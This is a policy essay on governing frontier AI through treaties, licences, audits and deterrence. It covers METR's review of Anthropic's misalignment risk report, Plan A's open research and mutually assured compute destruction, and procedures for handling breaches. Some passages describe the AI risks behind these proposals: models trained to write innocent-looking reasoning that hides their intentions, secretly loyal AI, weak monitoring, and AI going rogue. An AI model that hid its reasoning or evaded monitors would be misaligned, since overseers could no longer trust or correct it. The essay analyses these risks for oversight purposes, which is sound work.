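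On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's company) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) sets out their argument. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers say this amounted to a deal among rivals, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

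An essay and three public replies look like weak evidence of an agreement. Companies often say similar things in public without committing to anything, and the July statement asked the government to act, which the plaintiffs accept as legitimate. They also accept that any company may decide on its own to slow down, so they would not object to Anthropic's later six-week delay in training. The suit would be much stronger against a plan in which the laboratories agreed on common capability limits, as OpenAI proposed in November. Even a weak case can lead a company's lawyers to advise it against joining talks with other laboratories.

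Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem, suggesting in the essay that the government could mediate between the laboratories or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting the work. Altman is right about much of that work. A company needs no permission to publish a testing method, hire an auditor or disclose how its own model misbehaved. But agreeing with competitors on how fast they will all develop AI requires permission, or at least a willingness to take legal risk. Amodei's waiver might not be enough, since a waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover a resulting agreement.

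Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question about an exemption in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct, and it does not give some of the world's richest companies a legal shield that they might use for other purposes. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had that fear in mind when he told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would vote for an exemption.

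But guidance describes how officials intend to use their own powers. Private customers, such as the September plaintiffs, can still sue for triple damages, and only Congress could remove that risk.

A government could avoid the antitrust problem more simply by ordering the slowdown itself. If a statute limits every company's training runs, companies can comply without agreeing on anything with their rivals. The antitrust problem is therefore an argument against letting companies set the pace of development, and it hardly affects a treaty that national law puts into effect. The accord avoids the problem differently. Its signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and their common commitments are a set of controls and audits, so customers cannot easily complain of a joint slowdown.

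### What an outside reviewer can find out

Both the accord and most treaty drafts rely heavily on outside reviewers. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published an unusually informative example of such a review, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that people had not intended.

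METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This explanation is more useful to a regulator than a simple pass because it gives some idea of how long the pass will last. A model that is safe because it is weak will not stay safe as it improves, though a well-aligned model might.

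The review also found the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. A clean result is less reassuring when the review could easily have missed a danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's models are dangerous, and that reviews never raise false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the review would detect the danger nine times out of ten, but only to about 5% if it would detect it half the time, and the company could describe both results in the same words.

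Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, but METR had access to them. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An earlier METR exercise, its Frontier Risk Report, shows how companies can limit what a reviewer learns without lying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. A METR staff member who ran the project describes it on Planned Obsolescence. METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk, and could then ask only questions with an obvious connection to that argument. It could ask whether any models reasoned in a private code instead of English, and all four companies answered that theirs did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever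 they wanted. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss everything.

A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. METR has also tried placing a reviewer inside a company. In the first trial, one employee spent three weeks testing the company's defences and could not discuss the findings even with a manager. The writer wants to do much more embedded work, which seems right because a reviewer on the premises can notice things that nobody thought to ask about.

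These limits matter less for some rules than for others. An auditor with access to the job records can establish fairly well whether a training run stayed under a compute cap or whether a company ran the tests it promised. But nobody, including auditors, can yet reliably determine whether a model has dangerous goals. The accord calls for companies to monitor alignment and for auditors to judge that monitoring, so part of it is beyond current science. Each signatory also hires its own auditor, and an auditor who depends on a client for future work has some reason to be lenient.

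### Publishing the research

Plan A would replace much of this auditing with what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Everyone could see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and the curves that show how performance grows with scale. Anyone could also run any experiment that a company's own researchers can run. But nobody, including the researchers, could directly view or copy a model's weights, and customers' data would be protected from both researchers and the public. Governments and outside scientists would then examine the research, debate whatever worried them and perhaps agree to ban it.

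Requiring companies to open their training code would also make vague rules enforceable. Many companies have said they will avoid putting too much training pressure on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a model trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. It is hard to define in a statute how much pressure is too much, and several companies have applied some by accident. With open code, outsiders could see what a company was doing and object at once. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and a strong interest in catching a competitor. Openness might also expose an attempt to give a model secret loyalties before an army or a ministry came to depend on it.

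A company is tempted to race against a careful rival because racing puts it ahead. If the rival could copy each advance at once, that gain would disappear and restraint would become the better choice. But rivals could copy only ideas, not chips, so a company with more chips could still get ahead. Plan A therefore also regulates competition over compute.

Companies would object that the plan destroys their property. Planned Obsolescence favours the idea but acknowledges that it means forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property. This could be expensive in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay compensation. But the same ruling allowed the government to require disclosure in return for a licence, as long as companies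 knew the rule when they handed over the data. So a government could probably make openness a condition of future licences more cheaply than it could force companies to publish what they already know, though the companies would still lose a large part of what their investors had paid for.

The American government also has a reason to object, since its companies' secrets are a large part of its lead over China. Under Plan A, it would give up those secrets, and the limits on compute would probably shrink its hardware advantage too. In return, it would learn more about Chinese research than any intelligence agency could find out. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the lead is worth, which is much less if China can steal most of the secrets anyway.

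The objection about proliferation is harder to answer, because the plan makes each method public before anyone decides whether to ban it, and nobody can unpublish a method. A terrorist group with access to chips, or a country outside the agreement, would get the same research as everyone else.

A covert project would benefit most from open research. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it has about one two-hundredth of the compute available to open researchers. If published algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the project could reach the open researchers' starting point in about three years. At 1.5 times a year, it would need about 13. Openness is therefore fairly safe only with the limits on algorithmic progress that Plan A also includes. The parties could instead show new work to a smaller group of inspectors first and publish it later, but they would lose many of the outsiders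 who were supposed to spot problems.

The Planned Obsolescence writer expects that the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditing, but thinks it could still accomplish a great deal. Companies would keep their secrets, and auditors would still face some version of the problem of the unlocked doors.

### Promises, national licences and international licences

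An agreement can bind companies in broadly three ways. Companies can make voluntary promises, as in the accord. States can agree on common rules and license their own companies under them, as in the six-stage chain above. Or an international body can license companies directly.

| | Voluntary promises | National licences under common rules | International licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | The companies, sometimes with a government | States together, through national law | An international body |
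| Who can stop a training run | The company | The national regulator | The body, if states give it that power |
| Time needed to start | Months | Probably years | Probably longer |
| Antitrust risk in a joint slowdown | High | Low | Low, if national law requires the licence |
| Likeliest failure | A company drops a promise when it becomes expensive | A regulator goes easy on its own country's companies | A state lets its companies operate without the international licence |

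Voluntary promises work well for anything that companies would do willingly if somebody organised it. They also let legislators see how a rule works before making it compulsory. They work poorly for a limit that would make a company lose its lead, because the company can withdraw as soon as the limit starts to harm it.

National licensing leaves the power to punish with existing courts and regulators. Its weakness is that countries have to trust each other's regulators. The American aviation authority let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and most other countries relied on its approval. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and many other countries grounded the plane before the United States did, so having several regulators helped, but only after the second crash. An AI agreement would need foreign inspectors to check a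 regulator's decisions during a training run. With those inspections, national licensing looks like the most workable of the three for a strict limit.

An international AI licence could solve the problem of lenient regulators by having one body apply one standard to every company, but it would need national laws to back it. The closest existing model is the International Seabed Authority, which signs contracts directly with companies that want to explore for minerals on the deep ocean floor. Each company needs a member state to sponsor it, so national governments remain involved. The United States never joined the treaty behind the authority. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, and within days a Canadian company whose subsidiaries already held contracts with the authority applied for a permit through its American branch. An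 international AI licence would be just as easy to avoid unless every state with enough chips passed a law making it a crime to train AI without one.

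## Who would decide and what would happen to a violator

Laws and licences can hold companies to a limit, but governments still need a way to change the limit, judge whether somebody has broken it, and eventually lift it. One proposal gives two governments a veto over nearly everything, while another leaves the worst disputes to phone calls between presidents. These differences matter most when the parties disagree, because the rules then determine which side prevails by default.

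### Vetoes and votes

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. Every active decision needs consensus. A technical body under a director-general does the daily work, and either Council member can veto its decisions. Other countries can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt.

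Plan A is much looser. The United States and China make the first deal, then bring in most other major countries over a year or two to form the Consortium. Daniel Kokotajlo admits in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he and his co-authors "handwave" over how much power each country ends up with. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the other members will be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact.

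A body with wide membership would probably borrow its rules from existing treaties. The table shows how each arrangement might handle the three decisions.

| Decision | US-China council | Plan A | Body with wide membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a limit | The director-general can act at once for 30 days, then both members must agree | The two powers raise a common ceiling together and bargain over new methods | A large majority votes |
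| Judge a suspected breach | Both members must agree to inspect and to find a breach | Governments and the public study the evidence, and leaders bargain | Members vote, and the accused has at most one vote |
| End a restriction | Both members must agree, and there is no expiry date | Governments move on when they are confident of alignment, around 2040 in the scenario | Members vote at a conference on a fixed date |

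When the two Council members disagree, the existing rule stays in force. That is a good default when somebody wants to loosen a limit too early, but a fixed compute cap allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. If the director-general lowers the cap to offset a year of progress and one member refuses to confirm the change after 30 days, the old cap returns. The veto then helps whichever country wants more capable AI. Negotiators could reverse this by writing into the treaty a cap that keeps falling unless both members agree to stop it.

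Each new Council member would also have a veto. If every member has an independent 10% chance of refusing a necessary change, two members will both agree to it 81% of the time. Forty-one members, the number on the Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council, will all agree to it about 1% of the time.

Large bodies therefore usually vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority of members can speed up cuts in the chemicals the treaty covers, as long as it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The new schedule also binds those who voted against it. An AI agreement could require separate majorities of the AI powers and of all other members. But with only two AI powers, a majority of them means both, so each has a veto. If other countries could break the tie, Washington and Beijing would have to accept that they could be outvoted on a technology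 they both consider vital. Voting is more realistic for decisions about other countries.

Lifting a restriction is riskier than tightening one, since a mistake might be impossible to undo. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can control misuse. Whether these conditions have been met is a matter of judgement, and one veto could prolong the halt indefinitely. A country that was behind when the halt began might want it to continue, and its rival would struggle to tell whether its objections were sincere or tactical.

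Plan A would pause AI at roughly the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and Kokotajlo says governments could keep extending the pause if alignment remained unsolved. But neither he nor the plan specifies how many governments must agree to an extension. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty avoided this uncertainty by having a majority of its members decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

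### A suspected breach, step by step

Suppose American analysts see in satellite images that a Chinese data centre gives off far more heat than its declared work should produce. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the case would go like this:

1. Alarm. The United States notifies China, the director-general and the Council.
2. Explanation. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
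3. Inspection. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the Americans, they request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the Council agrees, China has 24 hours to open the doors. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search anyone who leaves. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.
4. Finding. The Council decides whether China broke the agreement. It need not prove intent, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence.
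5. Response. The Council can order extra monitoring, demand that China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that members use force.

China sits on the Council, so it could block the inspection, the finding and the response. It would also have to approve the individual inspectors. The procedure would work far better against a country without a seat, as long as neither member chose to protect it.

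The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its challenge inspections, has the opposite voting rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. This rule is better for catching a powerful cheat, but in nearly thirty years no member has requested a challenge inspection. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face an inspection in return.

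Blocking an inspection is some evidence of cheating. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the site is cheating, that a guilty government would refuse entry 90% of the time, and that an innocent one with military secrets to protect would refuse 30% of the time. After a refusal, the chance of cheating rises to 43%, which is alarming, but a president who bombed the site would still be more likely to hit an innocent site than a guilty one.

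Five days may also be too long, because a training run on 6,000 hidden chips could exceed the draft's cap in that time. A government with credible evidence can request an inspection immediately, but the Council has no deadline for agreeing to it. The draft's real safeguard against its two leading members is that each keeps its own intelligence services and may act without the Council's permission.

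A body with wide membership could at least reach a finding over the objections of the accused. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was revealed. The United States and China, unlike Iran, have vetoes on the Council and could block sanctions against themselves.

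### When officials explain the evidence away

Even when the evidence of a violation is excellent, the official who judges it may not want to believe it. An official who accepts that a rival has cheated must choose between several difficult responses, while one who accepts an innocent explanation need do nothing. A domestic regulator who approved a company's safety case also has a personal reason to dismiss the first warning signs as noise. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that Plan A itself considers the possibility that governments approve flawed safety cases.

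In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the breach until 1989. The radar was the size of a large building and was not yet working, so the six-year argument did little harm, but an AI training run could finish in a few weeks, long before such an argument was settled.

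The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred war games in which people play governments and companies. Kokotajlo reports that the players quite often turn to a worldwide shutdown, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. The games are not strong evidence of what real governments would do, because the people who designed them expect such an outcome, but they do suggest that governments could become willing to act only after they have lost the chance.

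Governments could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what a given reading means. They might agree that any data centre with an unexplained 1% discrepancy must stop work until its owner accounts for it. This would put the burden of proof on the owner instead of the officials. If the world had 500 declared sites and each had a 2% chance a year of an innocent discrepancy that large, ten would stop by mistake each year on average. That is tolerable because a site can start again, but an automatic rule is much harder to defend when the response is irreversible.

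### From publicity to force

The responses below run roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | Who could carry it out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Any government, inspector or company with the evidence | It may expose an intelligence source |
| Extra monitoring or a stop order | The governing body, with the host government's help | The violator can refuse |
| Cutting off chips, parts and repairs | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Installed chips keep working |
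| Trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans | Individual states, or the UN Security Council | They are slow, and five countries can veto UN sanctions |
| Cyber sabotage | The United States, China and a few others | The violator can repair the damage |
| Seizing chips or bombing data centres | A state with forces in reach | War |

The list favours the United States. American companies and allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so they could restrict a Chinese project's supplies far more than China could restrict an American project's. China's best equivalent is its dominance of rare-earth refining. Using it would hurt American industry generally but would not stop a training run that had already begun.

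The milder responses also take longer to work. Losing access to new chips might cripple a project over two years, but it makes almost no difference over two months. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea tested five more weapons by 2017. If an AI project needs only weeks to become dangerous, its rivals may have to skip most of the milder responses. Early detection therefore leaves more time for responses that don't kill anyone.

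Scher and colleagues call the last two rows "Protective Actions" and set conditions on them. A state needs credible evidence and should normally try sanctions and the Security Council first. It must keep the action proportionate, limit harm to civilians, publish its purpose as soon as security allows and stop when the threat ends. It may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

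These conditions would be useful against a small country that ignored everyone, but they would probably fail between the two main members, the United States and China. China would be unlikely to accept an American strike on one of its data centres as unprovocative just because it had signed a clause years earlier, and the United States could veto any finding that its strike was improper. The draft also has a weak legal basis for attacks on countries outside the agreement. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for force, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons.

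### Punishing a winner

A violator that built superintelligence might become too powerful for any government to punish. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) therefore proposes relying on the superintelligence itself, the only party that could still punish the violator. Governments and companies would publicly declare that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed agreement should lose more than they gain by breaking it. Future AI systems would learn of the declaration, perhaps from their training data. A system that shared ordinary human values would recognise the betrayal and either refuse to reward its makers or punish them.

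The idea is that if a developer cheats and builds an AI that cares about fairness, the AI may turn on its makers, but if it doesn't care about fairness, they can't trust it. The developer would hope for an AI that obeys its makers and ignores everybody else. Manheim accepts that this is possible, though disastrous and self-defeating for the developer, and hopes that most developers would not attempt it.

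The proposal depends mostly on that hope. A developer willing to break a treaty would presumably also be willing to train its AI to obey and to filter the declaration out of the training data. If the developer is 90% sure that the AI will stay loyal, the punishment must be more than nine times as large as the gain from a loyal AI to make cheating a bad bet. A penalty only slightly larger than the gain would deter only a developer who already doubted the AI's loyalty. Manheim claims only that the declaration would shift incentives marginally. It would take very little effort to make, but it could not replace the rules it is meant to reinforce.

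### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that deterrence might work without a treaty. Any government that feared a rival's AI project could damage it before it succeeded, first by hacking and in the extreme by bombing. Knowing this, no power would openly bid for dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and thought the world was already approaching it.

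Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to attack it works only if each side can see how far the other has got and can interrupt its progress. Both must also know roughly which step would provoke an attack and expect the conflict to go no further than that attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow outsiders some view into them.

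The main advantage of such a threat is that it could slow a race between countries that would never sign an agreement. But AI progresses in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war, so a government could gradually cross the danger line while its rival waited for something more dramatic. Sabotage also delays a project for only a limited time. If a cyberattack set a project back two months, its rivals would need six successful attacks a year to stop its progress, and the project would improve its defences after each one.

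The scheme might encourage an early strike. A country that thinks its rival will soon move its chips underground has to attack now or lose the ability to do so. The rival, expecting this, has a reason to hide its most advanced work, which makes verification harder. Deterrence also sets no common limit. It punishes a bid for dominance but does not address a careless company whose AI escapes while its government is only trying to keep up with rivals.

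### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction, governments deliberately place their new chips where the other side can destroy them, so that if the deal collapses, both lose what they have built since signing it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* treats this as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction, which also threatens data centres. But the arrangements differ, because malfunction threatens one country's bid for dominance and needs no agreement.

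Plan A needs this because it lets the number of chips grow while holding back the algorithms that could use them most dangerously. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calculates how fast an intelligence explosion would be if the plan collapsed. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, a year-long explosion would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures are very uncertain. Larsen estimates that each tenfold increase in research computing would make it six times faster, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Over the whole period, those bounds would shorten the year to between two hours and two and a half days.

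The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop unless China kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centres would be in Canada and would need messages from the United States. If either side caught the other cheating, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres. Both countries would keep roughly their pre-deal stock of chips in cold storage at home, so if the deal collapsed they would return to something like the balance they started with.

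Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, thinks the threat works only if the victim detects a violation quickly, can destroy the chips quickly, and is willing to do so. A delay of days at any of these points might make the threat fail, because the violator could copy its model and its best methods elsewhere before the bombs fell, or fly in troops to guard the data centres. Davidson suggests keeping the owner's armed forces out of the host country and training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for flaws in the verification equipment.

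Davidson worries most that countries would be unwilling to carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear weapons unused, and it could also keep a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, since it would lose its own. The damage would also go far beyond chips, because a cheat with its factories and robots intact could soon rebuild. Plan A therefore puts those in vulnerable zones as well, and by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

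Destruction would hurt China more than the United States. By 2040 in Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%, but in cold storage the shares are 80% and 8%. Destruction would therefore raise the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. China could punish American cheating only by making its own relative position much worse, while the United States would have far less reason to hesitate if China cheated. This imbalance makes the threat a poor foundation for an agreement between equals.

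Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, governments might let highly reliable AI systems bomb a proven violator's data centres without human approval. This would remove hesitation, but it would also remove the last chance to notice a mistake, and it would give weapons to AI under a deal meant to keep AI under control. If such a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 31%. Even at 1 in 100,000, it would be nearly 4%, and a single false alarm would wreck the economy that the deal was meant to protect.

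Adding more countries would make the arrangement even harder. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres would have to be within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer stop a European project on its own, and China and Europe might cheat together.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A treats its host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations even though they are sovereign countries with their own interests, and that "vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability". Kyle Corbitt, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, cannot see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres if the country was chosen because it is a soft target. The post replies that this is not an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work out. That may be right,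 but rent would not fully compensate a town for the risk of being attacked.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which would freeze the number of chips first and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Governments could always permit more chips later, whereas persuading them to destroy trillions of dollars' worth would be extremely hard. But better algorithms leak more easily to covert projects and may produce AI whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

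### The missing procedure

In July 2026 the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that Plan A is only half an agreement, because it explains in detail how each government could destroy the other's computing power but hardly explains how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that.

The essay's main example is a scene set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills on the job after its release. The economic value would be enormous, but regulators approve models by studying them before release, and that approval could become meaningless if a model kept changing. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. In the scenario, countries generally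 ban practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe.

According to the essay, governments sign agreements to replace contests of strength with something narrower and more predictable. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the critic's view, few governments would give a rival power over their economies without knowing how disputes would end, and a show of strength gives no reason to expect wise decisions.

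A dangerous advance in AI gives no signal as clear as a nuclear missile launch. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can see them. The critic asks readers to imagine nuclear deterrence if the only warning came from a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who had concluded that somebody might have launched. With warnings that uncertain, governments would reasonably fear that the threat would be used for some other purpose. China might trigger the destruction because its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, or an unstable president might trigger it for no good reason.

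The AI Futures Project replied that its team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. It said that public research and mutual vulnerability would still significantly improve on the present, even if countries had to improvise case by case.

The critic asks for more than procedures can deliver between great powers. The essay cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system as a model, but its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. Still, the reply gives up too easily. The objection is strongest for the period when the leaders are still arguing and nobody knows whether the Chinese company may carry on, but a treaty could settle that question without deciding who is right.

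Under Scher and colleagues' draft, developers working above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and either Council member can keep a method off it. Continual learning would have to wait until both governments accepted it. Plan A could adopt this rule, or a milder one that suspended any disputed method for 90 days while a joint panel studied it. China might resent the delay, but both governments would at least know whether the method was allowed when they called each other to discuss it.

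### Who controls the controllers

People who fear a dangerous AI company may have as much reason to fear the regulator that polices it. The regulator could have a record of where the world's chips are, keep inspectors in every large data centre and decide which research is legal. If two governments ran it together, they might use it to keep everyone else permanently behind. One of those governments or the companies might also capture it. Larsen expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure against regulation, and lists designing a regulator that can resist capture as unfinished work.

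Supporters reply that a race would concentrate power much more. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. The AI Futures Project fears that a tiny group, or one person, would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months and could in effect take over. Kokotajlo says only that Plan A would spread power more evenly than the other plans his group considered, not that it would spread power more evenly than today.

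The comparison depends heavily on what the governing body controls. A council that can only forbid training runs can still obstruct, spy and extort favours, but it has no superintelligence to enforce its wishes. A consortium that supervises billions of expert-level AIs, as in Plan A, has far more power to abuse. The halt therefore has a clear advantage over the managed slowdown on this point, at least while the halt lasts. The supporters' comparison is somewhat weaker if a race would not produce a superintelligence that its owners could control, though the world would then have a different and probably worse problem.

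Scher and colleagues propose to give the body narrow powers, make its work transparent and require several governments to agree before it acts. The director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can agree to remove them at any time. These rules would restrain an ambitious director-general and let each of the only two governments with a vote block the other. They would do little to stop those two from working together against everyone else.

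Plan A relies more on outsiders. Open research and competition among companies in several countries would make it harder to build AI that is secretly loyal to a president or chief executive. Voters would have honest AI advisers and a regular payment from AI's profits, so they would depend less on whoever owned the AI. Governments might also agree not to build AI that is exceptionally good at persuasion. Kokotajlo accepts that these measures are not enough, because a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still collude.

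One commenter on the July essay thinks this is the likely result. The commenter argues that every plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version that leaves power with the people carrying out the plan, and that those people will always prefer that version. For example, they could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules. The argument is too strong if it means that no government ever accepts a limit on itself, because many have. But they usually did so under pressure from courts, voters or rivals who could punish them for refusing. Publishing the evidence helps only where someone with that power can act on it.

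*Astral Codex Ten* explains that, as Plan A's last safeguard, governments would hand AI what the post calls the sovereignty layer of government once they were very certain it was aligned, perhaps around 2040. Presidents would still make ordinary policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. An aligned AI might be the best protection against tyranny that anyone has devised, but if officials were wrong to certify it as aligned, nobody would have the power to correct their mistake.

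## Why states would join and stay

No government has to accept inspectors, licences or a council with vetoes. Each will compare joining an agreement with what it could do outside one, and the United States, China, Taiwan and Kenya will probably reach different conclusions. Those conclusions will change as AI improves, so a state that joins gladly may later want to leave.

### What each state gives up and gains

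| State | Gives up | Gains | Could do outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its lead, some company profits and some secrets | Less danger from its own AI and from China's | Keep racing and use export controls to slow China |
| China | Freedom from foreign inspection, and a chance to overtake | Time to catch up, perhaps with American research or chips | Build its own chips and distil American models |
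| States in the chip supply chain | Sales, and some of the influence that comes from being indispensable | Safety, and whatever they can charge for cooperating | Sell to whoever pays, as far as Washington allows |
| Other middle powers | Plans for frontier models of their own | A say in the rules and access to AI | Host the data centres and researchers that members restrict |
| States with little AI | Little today, but perhaps a later chance to catch up | Access to AI and a share of its income | Offer a haven for restricted work |

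The United States seems to have the most to lose from limits on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), gives two reasons why the leading country might still restrain itself. First, he thinks that under current conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers, while nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on their owner. Second, superintelligence might let a president become a dictator at home, which nuclear weapons can't do. If Kokotajlo is right, Americans would have good reasons to want limits even if China had no AI.

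Those reasons do not persuade a president who discounts the danger. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Slowing AI development might hurt American politicians less than American companies. García Herrero reports in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that roughly two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, and that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But people who oppose data centres because of their electricity bills are not asking for a treaty, and many would be satisfied if the companies built somewhere else.

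China would gain time, and under Plan A its companies would also gain access to American algorithms. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that China's leaders might fully understand the danger and still refuse to join. They may prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under a consortium that exposes their research, constrains their armed forces and weakens the Party. The essay describes China as good at financing infrastructure and directing companies, but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work.

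China's options outside an agreement depend largely on its chip industry. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own. He said it was probably many years behind (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Bessent is right, access to chips is a valuable offer to China, but both the offer and the threat to withhold chips will lose their force if Chinese chips improve quickly.

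A cap on computing would reduce the sales of TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers, so their governments would want something in return. Taiwan's security is also at stake, because other countries' dependence on its factories gives them a reason to care about its defence. Including Taiwan would be awkward, since few states recognise it and China would object to its signing a treaty between states. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agreement would need a similar arrangement to cover the factories it depends on most.

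The United States is already organising its suppliers through Pax Silica. It and nine other participants recently signed a declaration on coordinating sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded with an article titled *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Such a group could help to enforce a joint limit, but China would first have to believe that the group's purpose had changed.

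Other middle powers have little influence separately. García Herrero's "N-2 problem" is that the United States and China talk to each other and leave out everyone else, including Europe. The London think tank Chatham House says in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) that middle powers are increasingly aware that they need to cooperate.

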